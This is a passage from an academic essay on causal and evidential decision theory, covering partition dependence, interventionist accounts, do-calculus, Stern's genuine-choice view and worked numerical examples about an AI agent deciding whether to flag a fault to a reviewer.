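The last partition gives the wrong result because the act influences which cell is actual. The agent's overall credence in a fix is 0.75. A fix is worth 100 and no fix is worth 0 whatever the agent does, so both acts have an expected utility of 75, and the calculation leaves out the flag's effect on the chance of a fix. The student who decided not to study made the same mistake, as does a basketball player in one of Stern's examples who sees no point in practising. If flagging lowered the payoff by one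 point, silence would have the higher expected utility under this partition even for an agent that was certain of H2, where a flag raises the chance of a fix from 0.5 to 0.9.

Some bad partitions are harder to spot. A contributor to the forum thread *Decision theory and partition dependence* partitions Newcomb's problem by whether the prediction is correct. With the 95 per cent predictor, taking one box then has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both has one of 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,001,000 = 51,000. These are the evidential values. The same happens in the reviewer case if we call the reviewer a match when the agent flags and has an expert, or stays silent and has none. The probability of a match is 0.82, and partitioning by match gives 72 for flagging and 18 for silence. Both partitions are bad because whether the prediction or the reviewer matches the choice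 is not settled until the agent chooses, even though the prediction and the reviewer are settled earlier.

Other partitions don't change the values. The agent still gets 40 and 50 if it divides the reviewer case into four cells, by disposition and reviewer, or if it divides by disposition alone. Gallow's theorem doesn't cover the division by disposition alone, because a disposition does not fix who the reviewer is. The values still match because the flag gives no further evidence about the reviewer once the disposition is given.

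Joyce's formula avoids the problem by using imaging, which makes the choice of partition irrelevant. Imaging on a flag gives a fix a probability of 0.55, so even the partition into fixed and not fixed yields 55. The same contributor to the thread calls this difference cosmetic, because anyone who defines the imaged probabilities has already decided what the act can affect. That seems right about the causal information, which both formulas require and Joyce's only moves from the choice of partition to the imaging function. But the move is somewhat useful in practice, because an agent that has the imaged probabilities can group outcomes however is convenient.

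### Small decisions

Joyce also objected that Lewis's hypotheses are too rich for people to use. Each one is maximally specific, covering everything the agent cares about and all the ways those things might depend on each act. Nobody can entertain such a proposition, let alone assign it a credence. People face "small-world" decisions, in which they consider only a few features of their situation.

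On Stern's reading, Lewis would let a simple counterfactual stand in for all the full hypotheses compatible with it. Stern doubts that this helps. Most people who would smoke in the smoking gene case would do so because they can't change their genes, and they have no view on how counterfactuals work. The philosopher Ellery Eells complained that a theory relying on counterfactuals may give the right answer for the wrong reason.

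Stern instead uses causal models as the K's. Each model consists of a causal graph over a few variables and a set of chances that satisfies the Causal Markov Condition, the assumption that a variable is independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. The agent spreads its credence over these models. A small model leaves open everything about the variables it omits, so it represents all the larger models that match it on the variables it includes.

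The agent's variables must, however, include every common cause of any two of them. In the training case, the agent may ignore the details of how a correction gets written, because these are only steps between the flag and the fix. But if some faults were both easier to notice and easier to fix, the type of fault would be a common cause of the flag and the fix, and the agent would have to include it. Stern admits that people often can't be sure they have included every common cause. On Stern's view, an ideally rational agent would include every variable it thinks might be a common cause and divide its credence between models in which the variable is one and models in which it isn't. This brings back some of the burden Joyce complained of, though far less than a maximally specific hypothesis would.

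Lewis's guarantee also fails for small models, because an incomplete hypothesis may omit some way in which the act affects which hypothesis is true. Stern thinks the models already cover the agent's influence, since they include the effects of its acts. If they didn't, Stern would require them to explicitly include any effect of the act on which hypothesis is true.

Schwarz raises the more serious difficulty that Newcomb's problem arguably contains only one K if the K's are causal models and the agent knows how reliable the predictor is. The reviewer case does too, because the agent knows the graph and all the probabilities and is unsure only about its disposition and its reviewer, which are variables inside the model. With only one hypothesis, U equals V, and the agent flags by 72 to 18. The training case avoids this problem if H1 and H2 count as two models with different chances for the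 arrow from flag to fix, but not if the regime is a variable in a single model. Using causal models as the K's is therefore not enough to remove the misleading news, and Stern's version also treats the act within each model as an intervention.

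## The interventionist view, which conditions on do(A)

Lewis and Skyrms kept misleading news out of expected utility by changing the weights in the formula. In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested keeping Jeffrey's formula and changing the event that the agent conditions on. Many philosophers who work with causal graphs now state causal decision theory in terms of interventions, though not all in the same way.

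### One rule and two events

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the dispute between evidential and causal theorists is misplaced. Both camps can agree that an agent should pick the option with the highest conditional expected utility. They differ over whether to condition on an event E or on a separate event I, an action to bring about E. Glymour and Meek trace this disagreement to "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making" (quoted in Stern, *Decision and Intervention*). The causal theorist thinks that an intervention occurs when someone decides, and the evidential theorist thinks it doesn't. Stern notes that Glymour and Meek take no side on this. They advise an agent to follow the causal theorist if it represents itself as intervening, and the evidential theorist if it doesn't.

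To see why the choice of event matters, add an intervention variable I to the graph of the reviewer case, with an arrow from I to the flag. Nothing in the graph causes I, and when an intervention occurs it settles whether the agent flags, whatever the agent's disposition. The only path from I to the reviewer now runs

I → flag ← disposition → reviewer.

Two arrows on this path point into the flag, which makes it a collider. Two causes of the same effect need not be correlated, and the Causal Markov Condition implies that a path through a collider carries no correlation unless the agent already has information about the collider or something it affects. The agent therefore learns nothing about its disposition or its reviewer from learning that an intervention produced the flag. It also learns that it flags, but the intervention fully accounts for that.

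Suppose interventions occur in one case out of five, regardless of disposition, and produce flags and silences equally often. The agent can then apply Jeffrey's formula to three different pairs of events:

| Event conditioned on | Flag | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| The act, without an intervention | 72 | 18 |
| The act, whatever produced it | 65.6 | 24.4 |
| An intervention to bring about the act | 40 | 50 |

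The top row repeats the evidential values, because without an intervention the agent's disposition still influences its act. In the middle row, the probability of an expert given a flag falls from 0.82 to 0.756, because some flags are no longer evidence of an expert. In the bottom row, the probability of an expert is 0.5 for either act, and the values match those of Lewis and Skyrms. Every row uses the same formula, as Glymour and Meek's diagnosis requires.

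### Deleting the factor for the act

The agent can also reach 40 and 50 without adding a variable or guessing how often interventions occur. In a causal graph that satisfies the Causal Markov Condition, the probability of a full combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of its value given the values of its direct causes:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | direct causes of Vᵢ)

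To compute the effect of do(A = a), delete the factor for A and keep every other factor:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(A = a)) = Π P(vᵢ | direct causes of Vᵢ), for every Vᵢ except A

This holds for combinations in which A has the value a, and all other combinations get probability zero. The result is usually called the truncated factorisation. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, traces it to the "manipulation theorem" of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. Their book *Causation, Prediction, and Search* presents the theorem as a consequence of the axioms for causal graphs.

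In the reviewer case, the product for a flag is P(disposition) × P(flag | disposition) × P(reviewer | disposition). Setting the flag removes the factor P(flag | disposition).

| Disposition and reviewer | Full product for a flag | Conditional on a flag | After do(flag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forthcoming, expert | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.81 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Forthcoming, no expert | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
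| Reticent, expert | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Reticent, no expert | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

Conditioning divides each of the full products by their sum, 0.5, which is the probability of a flag. This keeps the factor of 0.9 or 0.1 that made flags a sign of a forthcoming disposition. Intervening removes that factor, so the probability of an expert is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The expected utility of do(flag) is then 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (−10) = 40, and that of do(silence) is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

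The training case has a factor for the regime, one for the flag given the regime, and one for the fix given both. Setting the flag removes only the factor for the flag, so its influence on the fix remains:

P(fix | do(flag)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

P(fix | do(silence)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

The expected utilities are 55 and 65, so silence is better in both cases. These results for the training case depend on a graph in which the regime is a cause of the flag, because the deletion removes a correlation only if the graph contains the common cause behind it. Without the regime, the graph would have a single arrow from flag to fix. The flag would then have no causes, the deleted factor would be the plain probability of a flag, and the operation would return the evidential values of 76 and 74.

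Huber also gives an equivalent recipe. The agent conditions on the act within each combination of values of the act's direct causes, then averages the results, weighted by the prior probabilities of those combinations. This works because seeing the act and setting it lead to the same probabilities for everything else once its direct causes are known, and because setting the act doesn't change the probabilities of those causes. Like the partition formula, the recipe requires positivity. If no agent under H1 ever flagged, the agent would need a model that still described what a flag would do under H1.

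### Pearl's version and Hitchcock's

Pearl works with such models. In a structural causal model, an equation gives the value of each variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for whatever else affects the variable. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x. For Pearl, an agent's options come already described in this form, as in "paint the wall red" or "raise taxes", and the expected utility of an option is

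EU(x) = Σ Pₓ(y) × U(y)

Pₓ(y) is the agent's probability that outcome y would have prevailed had it performed do(X = x).

Pearl's third example of what goes wrong when an agent uses P(y | x) instead of P(y | do(x)) involves a doctor. The doctor might recommend a drug to men and to women, but not to a patient whose sex is undisclosed. In the reviewer case, the evidential values likewise favour silence when the disposition is known, whichever it is, but favour flagging when it is unknown. With the truncated factorisation, silence is better by 10 whether or not the disposition is known.

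Pearl thinks structural models also improve on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which looks to the possible worlds most similar to ours. People may judge similarity differently, yet they largely agree on causal claims. A modest set of equations is also easy to store, whereas it is hard to see how anyone could store and compare so many worlds. Still, the two approaches give similar results. Huber shows that an intervention in an acyclic structural model moves the probability of each background situation from the world it would ordinarily produce to the world it produces when the act is set. This is a form of imaging, the method Sobel and Joyce use, which explains why imaging on a flag also left the probability of an expert at 0.5.

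Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, agrees with Glymour and Meek that causal decision theory is best understood in terms of interventions. He applies causal graphs to agents with crystal balls or time machines, who may have exotic evidence, meaning knowledge of something that their choice may cause. According to Stern's *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, Hitchcock also defends a "causal decision metatheory", which requires anyone who takes up a decision problem to state the causal structure they are assuming and the question they are asking. An evidential theorist could accept this requirement about method, because drawing an arrow from regime to flag does not commit anyone to deleting the factor that the arrow represents.

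### An operation or an event

Writers on this subject often use do(A) for two different things. One is the operation just described, which changes a model. It has no probability, and using it doesn't require believing that anything in the world will carry it out. The other is an intervention event, like those that occurred in one case out of five above. Such an event has a probability, and an agent can condition on it as it would on a test result. In the reviewer case both give 40 and 50, so they are easy to confuse. They can differ when the agent is unsure which probabilities are correct, because an intervention event might then be evidence about them. Schwarz makes this point against Joyce's suggestion that conditioning on do(A) might amount to supposing the act counterfactually.

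Pearl needs do(A) only as an operation. Hitchcock seems to as well, since he values causal graphs for representing the effects of interventions so simply. Glymour and Meek are in a more awkward position because they need the intervention to be an event. They claim that both camps use one rule, and Jeffrey's formula conditions on events. Stern reports, however, that their intervention variable has a value for "no intervention" as well as one for each act, and that they treat "no intervention" as its actual value, which gives every real intervention probability zero.

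Stern concludes that this is no longer evidential decision theory. Jeffrey's theory uses standard conditional probabilities, which are undefined for an event of probability zero. It also uses what is likely given what the agent actually does, whereas Glymour and Meek's version uses what would be likely given a hypothetical act. Stern thinks their approach belongs with imaging and the other counterfactual methods of causal theorists. He says the same of Pearl's P(y | do(x)), which looks like a conditional probability but isn't one. Stern wants to derive causal advice from Jeffrey's rule, so he needs intervention events with positive probability.

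Huber takes the opposite view. In his account, someone who intervenes learns that the act has occurred, that it was made to occur, and that the background situation has not changed. A rational agent should condition on its total evidence, so it should condition on all three. The causal decision theory of Glymour, Meek and Hitchcock would then be a form of evidential decision theory, and like Jeffrey's theory, it would give the same answer however the states are partitioned.

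Huber's own formula suggests that Stern is closer to the truth. It conditions on the act within each background situation and then averages over the situations:

Pₓ(y) = Σ P(y | x, u) × P(u)

Ordinary conditioning on x would weight the situations by P(u | x). Using P(u) instead separated Lewis and Skyrms from Jeffrey, and it accounts for the whole difference between 0.5 and 0.82 in the reviewer case. Huber could reply that the agent conditions on the proposition "the flag has been made to occur". But that proposition would then need a positive probability, and he would be relying on an intervention event after all.

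### What the graphs make easier

With the right causal graph, an agent can sometimes estimate an effect from records of what others did, without the randomised experiment that MacDermott and colleagues thought necessary. For the 1,000 agents in the training case, averaging the fix rates of the two regimes with equal weight gives 0.55 after a flag and 0.65 after silence, the same as deleting the factor. This method requires a record of each agent's regime and knowledge that no other common cause was at work. Whether there was another common cause cannot be determined from the table of results.

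Graphs also help philosophers find new test cases. Stern used the rules about colliders to construct a Newcomb problem that he believes is new. Muggsy lives on a planet where one gene causes shortness and lung cancer, and another causes shortness and a tendency to smoke. Smoking does not cause cancer there. Muggsy knows he is short, but not which gene he has. He would dislike smoking and would hate to get cancer.

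If Muggsy abstains, he has less reason to think he has the smoking gene, so the cancer gene becomes a more likely explanation of his height. The evidential view therefore gives him a reason to smoke, even though he dislikes it. Unlike in the reviewer case, the act and the bad outcome have no common cause. They are correlated only because Muggsy knows about a collider, his shortness, which both genes affect. An intervention to abstain gives no evidence about the smoking gene, and so none about the cancer gene. If Muggsy conditions on interventions, he has no reason to smoke.

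Stern finds the view's diagnosis of the Newcomb dispute its most attractive feature. Papineau thought it needed no argument that an agent should make good results probable. If Glymour and Meek are right, a causal theorist can agree with him and still take both boxes. The two camps could then argue about whether a choice is an intervention, instead of appealing to intuitions about rival rules. An agent in Newcomb's problem has some reason to deny that its choice is an intervention, since the predictor has an excellent record and could not foresee an intervention that was independent of everything the prediction is based on.

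### Sjölander's structural framework

Decision theorists often claim that one theory does better than another without saying how they measure this. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, tries to fix the problem with structural equations. An agent is one particular setting of all the error terms, written ε, and a population is a probability distribution over such settings. U(a) is the utility an agent would get if an outside intervention set its act to a. Each agent also has a subjective model m of the population it belongs to. Sjölander uses these to define three theories by what each tells the agent to maximise:

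| Theory | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Evidential | E(U \| A = a; m) |
| Causal | E(U(a); m) |
| Personal | E(U(a, ε) \| ε; m) |

The evidential and causal quantities are averages over the population. Under Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, the agent should instead maximise the utility that it in particular would get.

Sjölander scores a decision theory d from the standpoint of a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow it, for example through education. The score is E(U(d)), the average utility in the population if an intervention made everyone follow d. Ranking the theories requires two assumptions: each agent's model must be right about the quantity its theory uses, and the theory must affect utility only through the acts it leads to. Under these assumptions, causal decision theory scores at least as well as evidential decision theory, and personal decision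 theory scores at least as well as any theory.

In the training case, evidential agents would all flag and causal agents would all stay silent. Out of 1,000 faults, the policy-maker would get 550 fixed with evidential agents and 650 with causal agents. Agents that followed personal decision theory would each choose whichever act would get their own fault fixed, if either would. Silence would work for 80 per cent of agents under H1 and flagging for 90 per cent under H2, so at least 850 faults would get fixed.

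These results are weaker than they look because they compare agents that know how their own case would turn out with agents that know only averages. An agent with a correct personal model assigns probability 1 to the true outcome of each act, whereas the agent in the training case doesn't even know which regime it is in. Sjölander also notes that evidential and causal utility are the same for a single agent with a correct model, so the success of personal decision theory cannot favour either side of the older dispute.

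Causal decision theory's win follows almost directly from the measure. When everyone performs the same act a, the score is E(U(a)), which causal agents maximise by definition. An evidential theorist could fairly object to being judged by what happens under an intervention, but the measure does make the disagreement precise. The evidential agents expected 76 from flagging because that was the average among agents who flagged of their own accord, and they got 55 once everyone flagged.

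In Newcomb's problem Sjölander drops the assumption that a theory affects utility only through acts. The predictor may pick up signs of the agent's decision theory from its eye movements or neural activity, so Sjölander draws an arrow from the theory to the prediction. Let x be the small sum and z the large one, and suppose the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction is higher if everyone follows causal rather than evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory has the better score if

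Δ < x / z

With $1,000 and $1,000,000 in the boxes, the threshold is 0.001, so evidential decision theory scores better if making people causal rather than evidential raises the chance of a two-box prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Causal agents in the same model still take both boxes, because setting the act alone doesn't change the prediction. The policy-maker sets the decision theory instead, and both the act and the prediction follow from it.

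## Whether an agent's own choice is an intervention

Sjölander's policy-maker sets the agents' actions from outside, whereas an agent's own choice comes from the same beliefs, desires and habits that others may have used to predict it. This difference is easy to overlook because, in ordinary speech, anyone who acts on purpose intervenes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* notes that an intervention in the technical sense has no essential connection with human action.

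Stern explains that to regard its choice as an intervention, an agent must believe that the act has a cause that the model leaves out and that is independent of the causes the model includes. The agent must also believe that the intention it forms by deliberating is such a cause. Schwarz objects to each belief.

### Acts without an independent cause

A predictor can make mistakes because the agent's disposition doesn't settle the choice, or because the predictor can't read the disposition clearly. Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which all the mistakes are of the second kind. The disposition fully determines the choice and also produces the predictor's evidence, which is sometimes misleading. Since nothing else influences the choice, no independent cause could set it, and no event corresponds to do(A).

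With a small change, the reviewer case fits this description. Suppose forthcoming agents always flag and reticent agents never do, while the developer's tests are as unreliable as before. The probability of an expert is then 0.9 given a flag and 0.1 given silence, so the evidential values are 80 for flagging and 10 for silence. Someone who follows Glymour and Meek and wants to condition on an intervention to flag can't do so, because this case contains no such intervention.

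Schwarz thinks such an agent still has a real choice. It lacks only libertarian freedom, the power to act in ways that earlier causes don't determine. Philosophers dispute whether that idea makes sense, and almost nobody thinks robots have such freedom. Many people study decision theory because they want to program robots, and a theory that applied only to agents with libertarian freedom would be of no use to those people.

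Stern also considers a perfect predictor, meaning one whose prediction would match the act in every possible circumstance. The act then has no independent cause, since such a cause would sometimes make the two differ. Intervention may also be impossible when the predictor is fallible. In one example, each act has a 95 per cent chance of matching the prediction, and no hidden variable explains the misses. An independent cause of the act would change that chance, so there can't be one. In another, the predictor errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The subject can't control the air pressure, so again she should be certain that she isn't intervening.

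### Noise as an intervention

Sometimes an act has an independent cause, but one that is unsuitable for evaluating the agent's choice. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in an agent's muscles occasionally make it take one box, whatever its disposition. These fluctuations meet the technical definition of an intervention, but the agent doesn't control them and they don't respond to its beliefs or desires. Conditioning on such an intervention would therefore evaluate having a muscle twitch rather than choosing to take one box.

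Noise of this kind can reproduce the reviewer case. Suppose that in four runs out of five the agent's disposition determines the act, so forthcoming agents flag and reticent agents stay silent. In the remaining runs, noise in the program's output determines the act, and flagging and silence are equally likely. Forthcoming agents then flag with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and reticent agents with probability 0.1, as in the reviewer case.

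| What settles the act | Share of runs | Value given a flag | Value given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | 0.8 | 80 | 10 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 40 | 50 |
| Either | 1 | 72 | 18 |

The values for noise are the same as those do(A) gave, and they favour silence. But they describe runs in which the agent's reasoning had no effect on what it did, which excludes any run where the agent stays silent because it has worked out that silence is better.

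The two objections make it difficult for interventionists to treat an agent's own choice as an intervention. An act counts as an intervention only if its cause is independent of whatever else the agent is reasoning about. But for the act to be the agent's own, it must respond to the agent's beliefs and desires, which have causes of their own. In the reviewer case, one of those causes is the disposition that the developer tested.

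### The genuine-choice reply

Interventionists can answer by narrowing what counts as a choice, as Stern does in *The Chances of Choices*. On this view, a choice is genuine only if it is causally autonomous, meaning that none of the other factors under consideration causes it, and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. An agent in Newcomb's problem may well be confident that it isn't intervening, but it should then be equally confident that it isn't making a genuine choice. It should set aside the possibilities in which it isn't intervening and, in Stern's words, "choose only for your intervening self".

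A driver who suspects that her steering has failed should still steer as if it works, because if it has failed, nothing she does with the wheel affects where the car goes. The reply has to assume that deliberation would likewise make no difference for an agent whose disposition determines its act. But that agent's deliberation is one of the steps by which its disposition leads it to flag or stay silent, and if it had deliberated differently, it would have acted differently.

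Stern's *Diagnosing Newcomb's Problem with Causal Graphs* (2018) uses the idea of genuine choice to explain why philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. If you think you should take both boxes, you should also think that perhaps the predictor can't foresee your choice. To the extent that the norms of rationality apply to you, you are one of the few people who choose unpredictably. Like Glymour and Meek, Stern concludes that the dispute "appears to turn on how exactly agency should be causally represented".

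Gallow rejects this conclusion in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the volume that contains Stern's chapter. He agrees that an evidential theorist's advice depends on whether the choice is predictable. But a causal theorist recommends taking both boxes either way, so the two theorists can agree completely about the nature of choice and still disagree about what to do. In the reviewer case, a causal theorist would recommend silence whether disposition or noise settled the act, because the reviewer is already in place.

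The volume contains evidence for Gallow's view. James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory in it, lists conditions that a decision must meet to be a Newcomb problem. According to Gallow, one of them is that the agent is certain it will perform an act if and only if it was in the matching brain state earlier. An agent that thinks its choice may be unpredictable is therefore not facing a Newcomb problem as Joyce defines it, so Joyce evidently doesn't think that causal decision theory needs unpredictable agents.

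### A deterministic program

The genuine-choice reply is hardest to apply to a plainly deterministic agent. Suppose a program has fixed weights and no randomness in its output. Before assigning the reviewer, the developer runs a copy on the same input, then assigns an expert if and only if the copy flags. The program knows all this but hasn't finished comparing its options. Flagging would then be conclusive evidence of an expert, so its evidential value is 90, compared with 0 for silence.

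If only causally autonomous choices are genuine, the program has no genuine choices to make. An interventionist could accept this and say that decision theory provides no recommendation for the program. But the program will either flag or stay silent, and it may do so by calculating expected utilities, so its designer still needs to know which calculation it should perform. The program also can't base its choice only on the possibilities in which it intervenes, because it is certain that there are none, and probabilities conditional on an intervention would therefore be undefined.

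The reply works better for a program that is unsure whether it is deterministic. Such a program could base its decision entirely on the possibility that it acts autonomously, which it thinks very unlikely. It would then ignore the likely possibility that it is deterministic, even though its deliberation also affects what it does in that case.

Stern defends a weaker account, on which an agent has a decision to make if it doesn't yet know what it will do and believes that it will do whatever it decides. Deciding then rules out something that was possible as far as the agent knew, even if earlier events had already ruled it out. Stern points out that everyone is in this position. It may already be true or false that you will go for a walk in five minutes, but you can still deliberate about whether to go.

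Stern takes this account from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who was answering J. L. Mackie. Mackie held that if a person's character determines their choice, it is pointless to ask what choice would be reasonable. Dummett replied that the question would be pointless only for someone who expected to be unable to carry out their decision, such as a person who thought they would end up taking both boxes however hard they tried to take one. By this test, a program that would flag no matter what its calculation returned has no decision to make, but a program whose flagging depends on the calculation does. This test seems better because it separates programs that can use advice from those that can't.

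It doesn't follow that the program should flag. Dummett and Stern think that someone facing a perfect predictor should take one box, but that conclusion requires the further claim that they should use evidential probabilities. Schwarz agrees that a determined agent can choose, and he takes this as a reason to return to Lewis and Skyrms. Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* offers another way to account for the causes of the act. Its "reflexive" models represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its act, and Spohn argues that they allow a causal decision theorist to take one box.

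### Agents that are unsure whether they intervene

In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern argues that Glymour and Meek's advice isn't general enough, because an agent can reasonably be unsure whether it is intervening. In two of his cases, the perfect predictor and the air-pressure predictor, the agent should be certain that it isn't intervening, and Stern thinks the evidential view is right there.

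Stern's example of Moriah is at the other extreme. Moriah wants yellowish skin for her Halloween zombie costume. She knows that yellowish skin is correlated with fatigue, because iron deficiency causes both. But her plan to colour her skin has nothing to do with her iron levels, so she should be certain that she is intervening and should ignore the correlation.

Some cases fall between these, and the agent has real doubt about whether its choice is an intervention. Suppose that ten of a hundred subjects in Newcomb's problem temporarily have libertarian free will without knowing it, and that the predictor makes errors only about those ten. Each subject then has good reason to be 10 per cent confident that it is intervening.

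It is natural to mix the two theories in proportion to this confidence. If c is the agent's credence that it is intervening, the mixed value of an act is

H(A) = c × EU(do(A)) + (1 − c) × V(A)

With the 95 per cent predictor and the usual prizes, an agent following this rule would take both boxes only if c were above 899/900, or about 99.9 per cent. The threshold is lower in the reviewer case, at about 84 per cent, because flagging is worth 40c + 72(1 − c) and silence is worth 50c + 18(1 − c).

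Stern rejects this rule because an agent can fail to intervene in more than one way. He adds to Moriah's story that children who are obsessed with Halloween tend both to colour their skin and to be unpopular at school. Moriah doesn't want to be unpopular, and she can't tell whether she has the obsession. It might be influencing her plan, so she is no longer certain that she intervenes. The rule then makes her give some weight to everything that yellowish skin indicates, including fatigue, even though she still knows that her plan has nothing to do with iron deficiency. V(A) conditions on yellowish skin, which both the obsession and the deficiency can cause, so it can't separate the correlation with unpopularity, which might matter, from the correlation with fatigue, which doesn't.

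His own proposal, generalised interventionist decision theory, conditions on the agent's intention instead:

G(A) = Σ Cr(K) × V(I_A & K)

Here I_A is the intention to perform A, and the K's are causal models, as in his earlier theory. The agent doesn't decide in advance whether its intention is an intervention. In some models nothing else causes the intention, and conditioning on it gives the same result as do(A). In others a background factor causes the intention, which is then evidence about that factor. Moriah considers models in which the obsession influences her plan, but none in which iron deficiency does, so the prospect of unpopularity can affect her decision but the prospect of fatigue can't.

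When there is only one background factor and the agent always carries out its intention, the two rules agree. So in the reviewer case, Stern's theory also favours silence only if the agent is more than about 84 per cent confident that its disposition isn't producing its intention. In the training case, with the regime treated as a variable within each model, silence is better once this confidence exceeds one sixth.

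The theory implies that a smoker who believes in the smoking gene, and thinks it may be influencing the decision, has some reason to abstain. Most philosophers reject this, and even many evidential theorists have tried to avoid it, for example with the tickle defence. Stern supports the theory with a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like them dead unless you are one yourself, and you are convinced that only a psychopath would press the button. If you treat your choice as an intervention and think you are unlikely to be a psychopath, you should press it. Most people think you should not, and Stern's theory also implies this.

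Stern suggests that people assume by default that they are intervening. In Egan's case, whether pressing is a good idea depends on whether you are a psychopath, so you think about that possibility and then notice that pressing would be evidence of it. Smoking is better than abstaining with or without the gene, so nothing prompts you to consider whether you have it. This explanation is speculative, and someone who trusts the common judgement about smoking could equally say that Egan's case distracts people. If Stern is right, the reviewer case should feel like the smoking case, because silence is better with either reviewer, and the training case should feel more like Egan's.

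Schwarz sees the same consequence as a defect. In *IDT again*, written after a conversation with Stern, he observes that an agent's decision in Newcomb's problem can hardly be an independent cause of its act, since the agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever it decides. Even Stern's earlier theory, which conditions on do(A) within each causal model, would then have the agent act on a merely evidential correlation. Schwarz had hoped that causal models could serve as dependency hypotheses without any mention of interventions, but the conversation left him more doubtful about using them in decision theory at all. Stern has since returned to Glymour and Meek's idea and now defends it by constraining the chances of genuine choices.

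### Intervention Independence

A recent theorem states conditions under which an artificial agent's acts do count as interventions. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, study errors in the causal reasoning of large language models, and they need to know when such a model can learn about causes from the results of its own acts. They define a condition called Intervention Independence. An act that sets a variable X meets it if the agent's control signal determines the value of X, independently of X's usual direct causes and of the error term for X. If the condition holds, then for every other variable Y in the model

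P(Y | the agent sets X to x) = P(Y | do(X = x))

The proof shows that such an act changes the model just as Pearl's operation does, so the agent can estimate the act's effect directly from what happens afterwards, without adjusting for common causes. Chang and Geng apply this to agents that call software tools, run code or write to databases. They say the condition fails when the process that the agent is reasoning about also mediates the act, as when a model tries to intervene by rephrasing a prompt to itself.

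The condition as worded is slightly too weak. Suppose patients used to take a drug at random, and a doctor now assigns it according to age. The doctor's decisions are independent of whatever used to determine who took the drug, but if age also affects recovery, a difference in recovery between patients who get the drug and those who don't may be partly due to age. The control signal must therefore also be independent of anything that affects Y by a route that doesn't pass through X. With that addition the theorem is sound, but it doesn't settle whether choices are interventions, because the two sides disagree about whether choices meet the independence condition.

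In the reviewer case the condition fails. The control signal is whatever process inside the agent leads to a flag or to silence. The agent's disposition influences that process and also influenced the developer's tests. The probability that the reviewer is an expert is 0.82 given a control signal to flag and 0.5 under do(flag), so the equation in the theorem is false. The equation is also false in the training case, where the regime has shaped the agent and also affects the chance of a fix.

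The same agent could meet the condition with respect to another variable. If it deletes a file to see whether another program crashes, and nothing that influenced its decision also affects that program, the deletion is an intervention with respect to the crash. Moriah likewise intervened with respect to her iron levels, but perhaps not her popularity. So whether a choice is an intervention depends on which other variables the agent cares about, and an agent can't settle the question for every variable by deciding that it is free.

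The developer could make the condition hold in the reviewer case by overriding the agent's output in randomly selected runs. The agent could do something similar by tossing a coin and acting on the result. Either method would remove the correlation between the flag and the reviewer, but only because the decision would no longer depend on the agent's reasoning, as happened with the noise.

### The operation without the event

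One can still calculate with do(A) despite these difficulties. Even in the version of the reviewer case where the disposition determines the act, deleting the factor for the flag gives 40 for flagging and 50 for silence.

But the agent needs a reason to base its choice on the result. It can't appeal to the evidence that an intervention would provide, because it may be certain that no intervention will occur. Stern notes that one can instead read P(y | do(x)) as the probability of y on the supposition that the agent flags while everything the flag doesn't influence stays as it is. Causal theorists think this is the right supposition because the reviewer is already in place. An evidential theorist can ask why an agent should suppose that its act's usual causes don't influence it when it knows that they will. Lewis and Jeffrey would have disagreed in the same way, even if they agreed entirely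 about how choices come about.

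## Why interventions can still be correlated with what they do not cause

Suppose an interventionist has answered these objections, so that the agent's choice really is an intervention event. The choice can still be evidence about things it doesn't influence if the agent is unsure which causal model is correct, or if it already knows something about the outcome of its choice. Conditioning on the choice is therefore not always safe, even though the Causal Markov Condition seems to make an intervention independent of everything the act doesn't affect.

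### Uncertainty about the chances

Schwarz illustrates the problem of uncertain models with a variant of the smoking gene case. An act A and an outcome O have a common cause, and an intervention I can set A independently of that cause. The agent is certain of this causal structure but assigns a credence of one half to each of two hypotheses about the chances of I and O. I and O each have a chance of 0.9 on the "high" hypothesis and 0.1 on the "low" hypothesis.

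I and O are independent on both hypotheses, so an agent that knew which was true would learn nothing about O from I. This agent doesn't know. Its credence in O starts at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and its credence in I is also 0.5. Learning that the intervention occurs is evidence for the high hypothesis:

Cr(high | I) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9

Cr(O | I) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The agent's credence in O therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.82, although the agent is certain that I neither causes O nor shares a cause with it. If O is desirable, Glymour and Meek's rule gives the agent a reason to do A. Schwarz concludes that the rule is not a recognisably causal decision theory.

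The figures are the same as in the reviewer case, where a flag raised the probability of an expert from 0.5 to 0.82. That correlation came from the agent's disposition, so cutting the arrow from disposition to flag removed it. Here the correlation remains under intervention because it comes from the agent's ignorance of the chances, and there is no arrow to cut.

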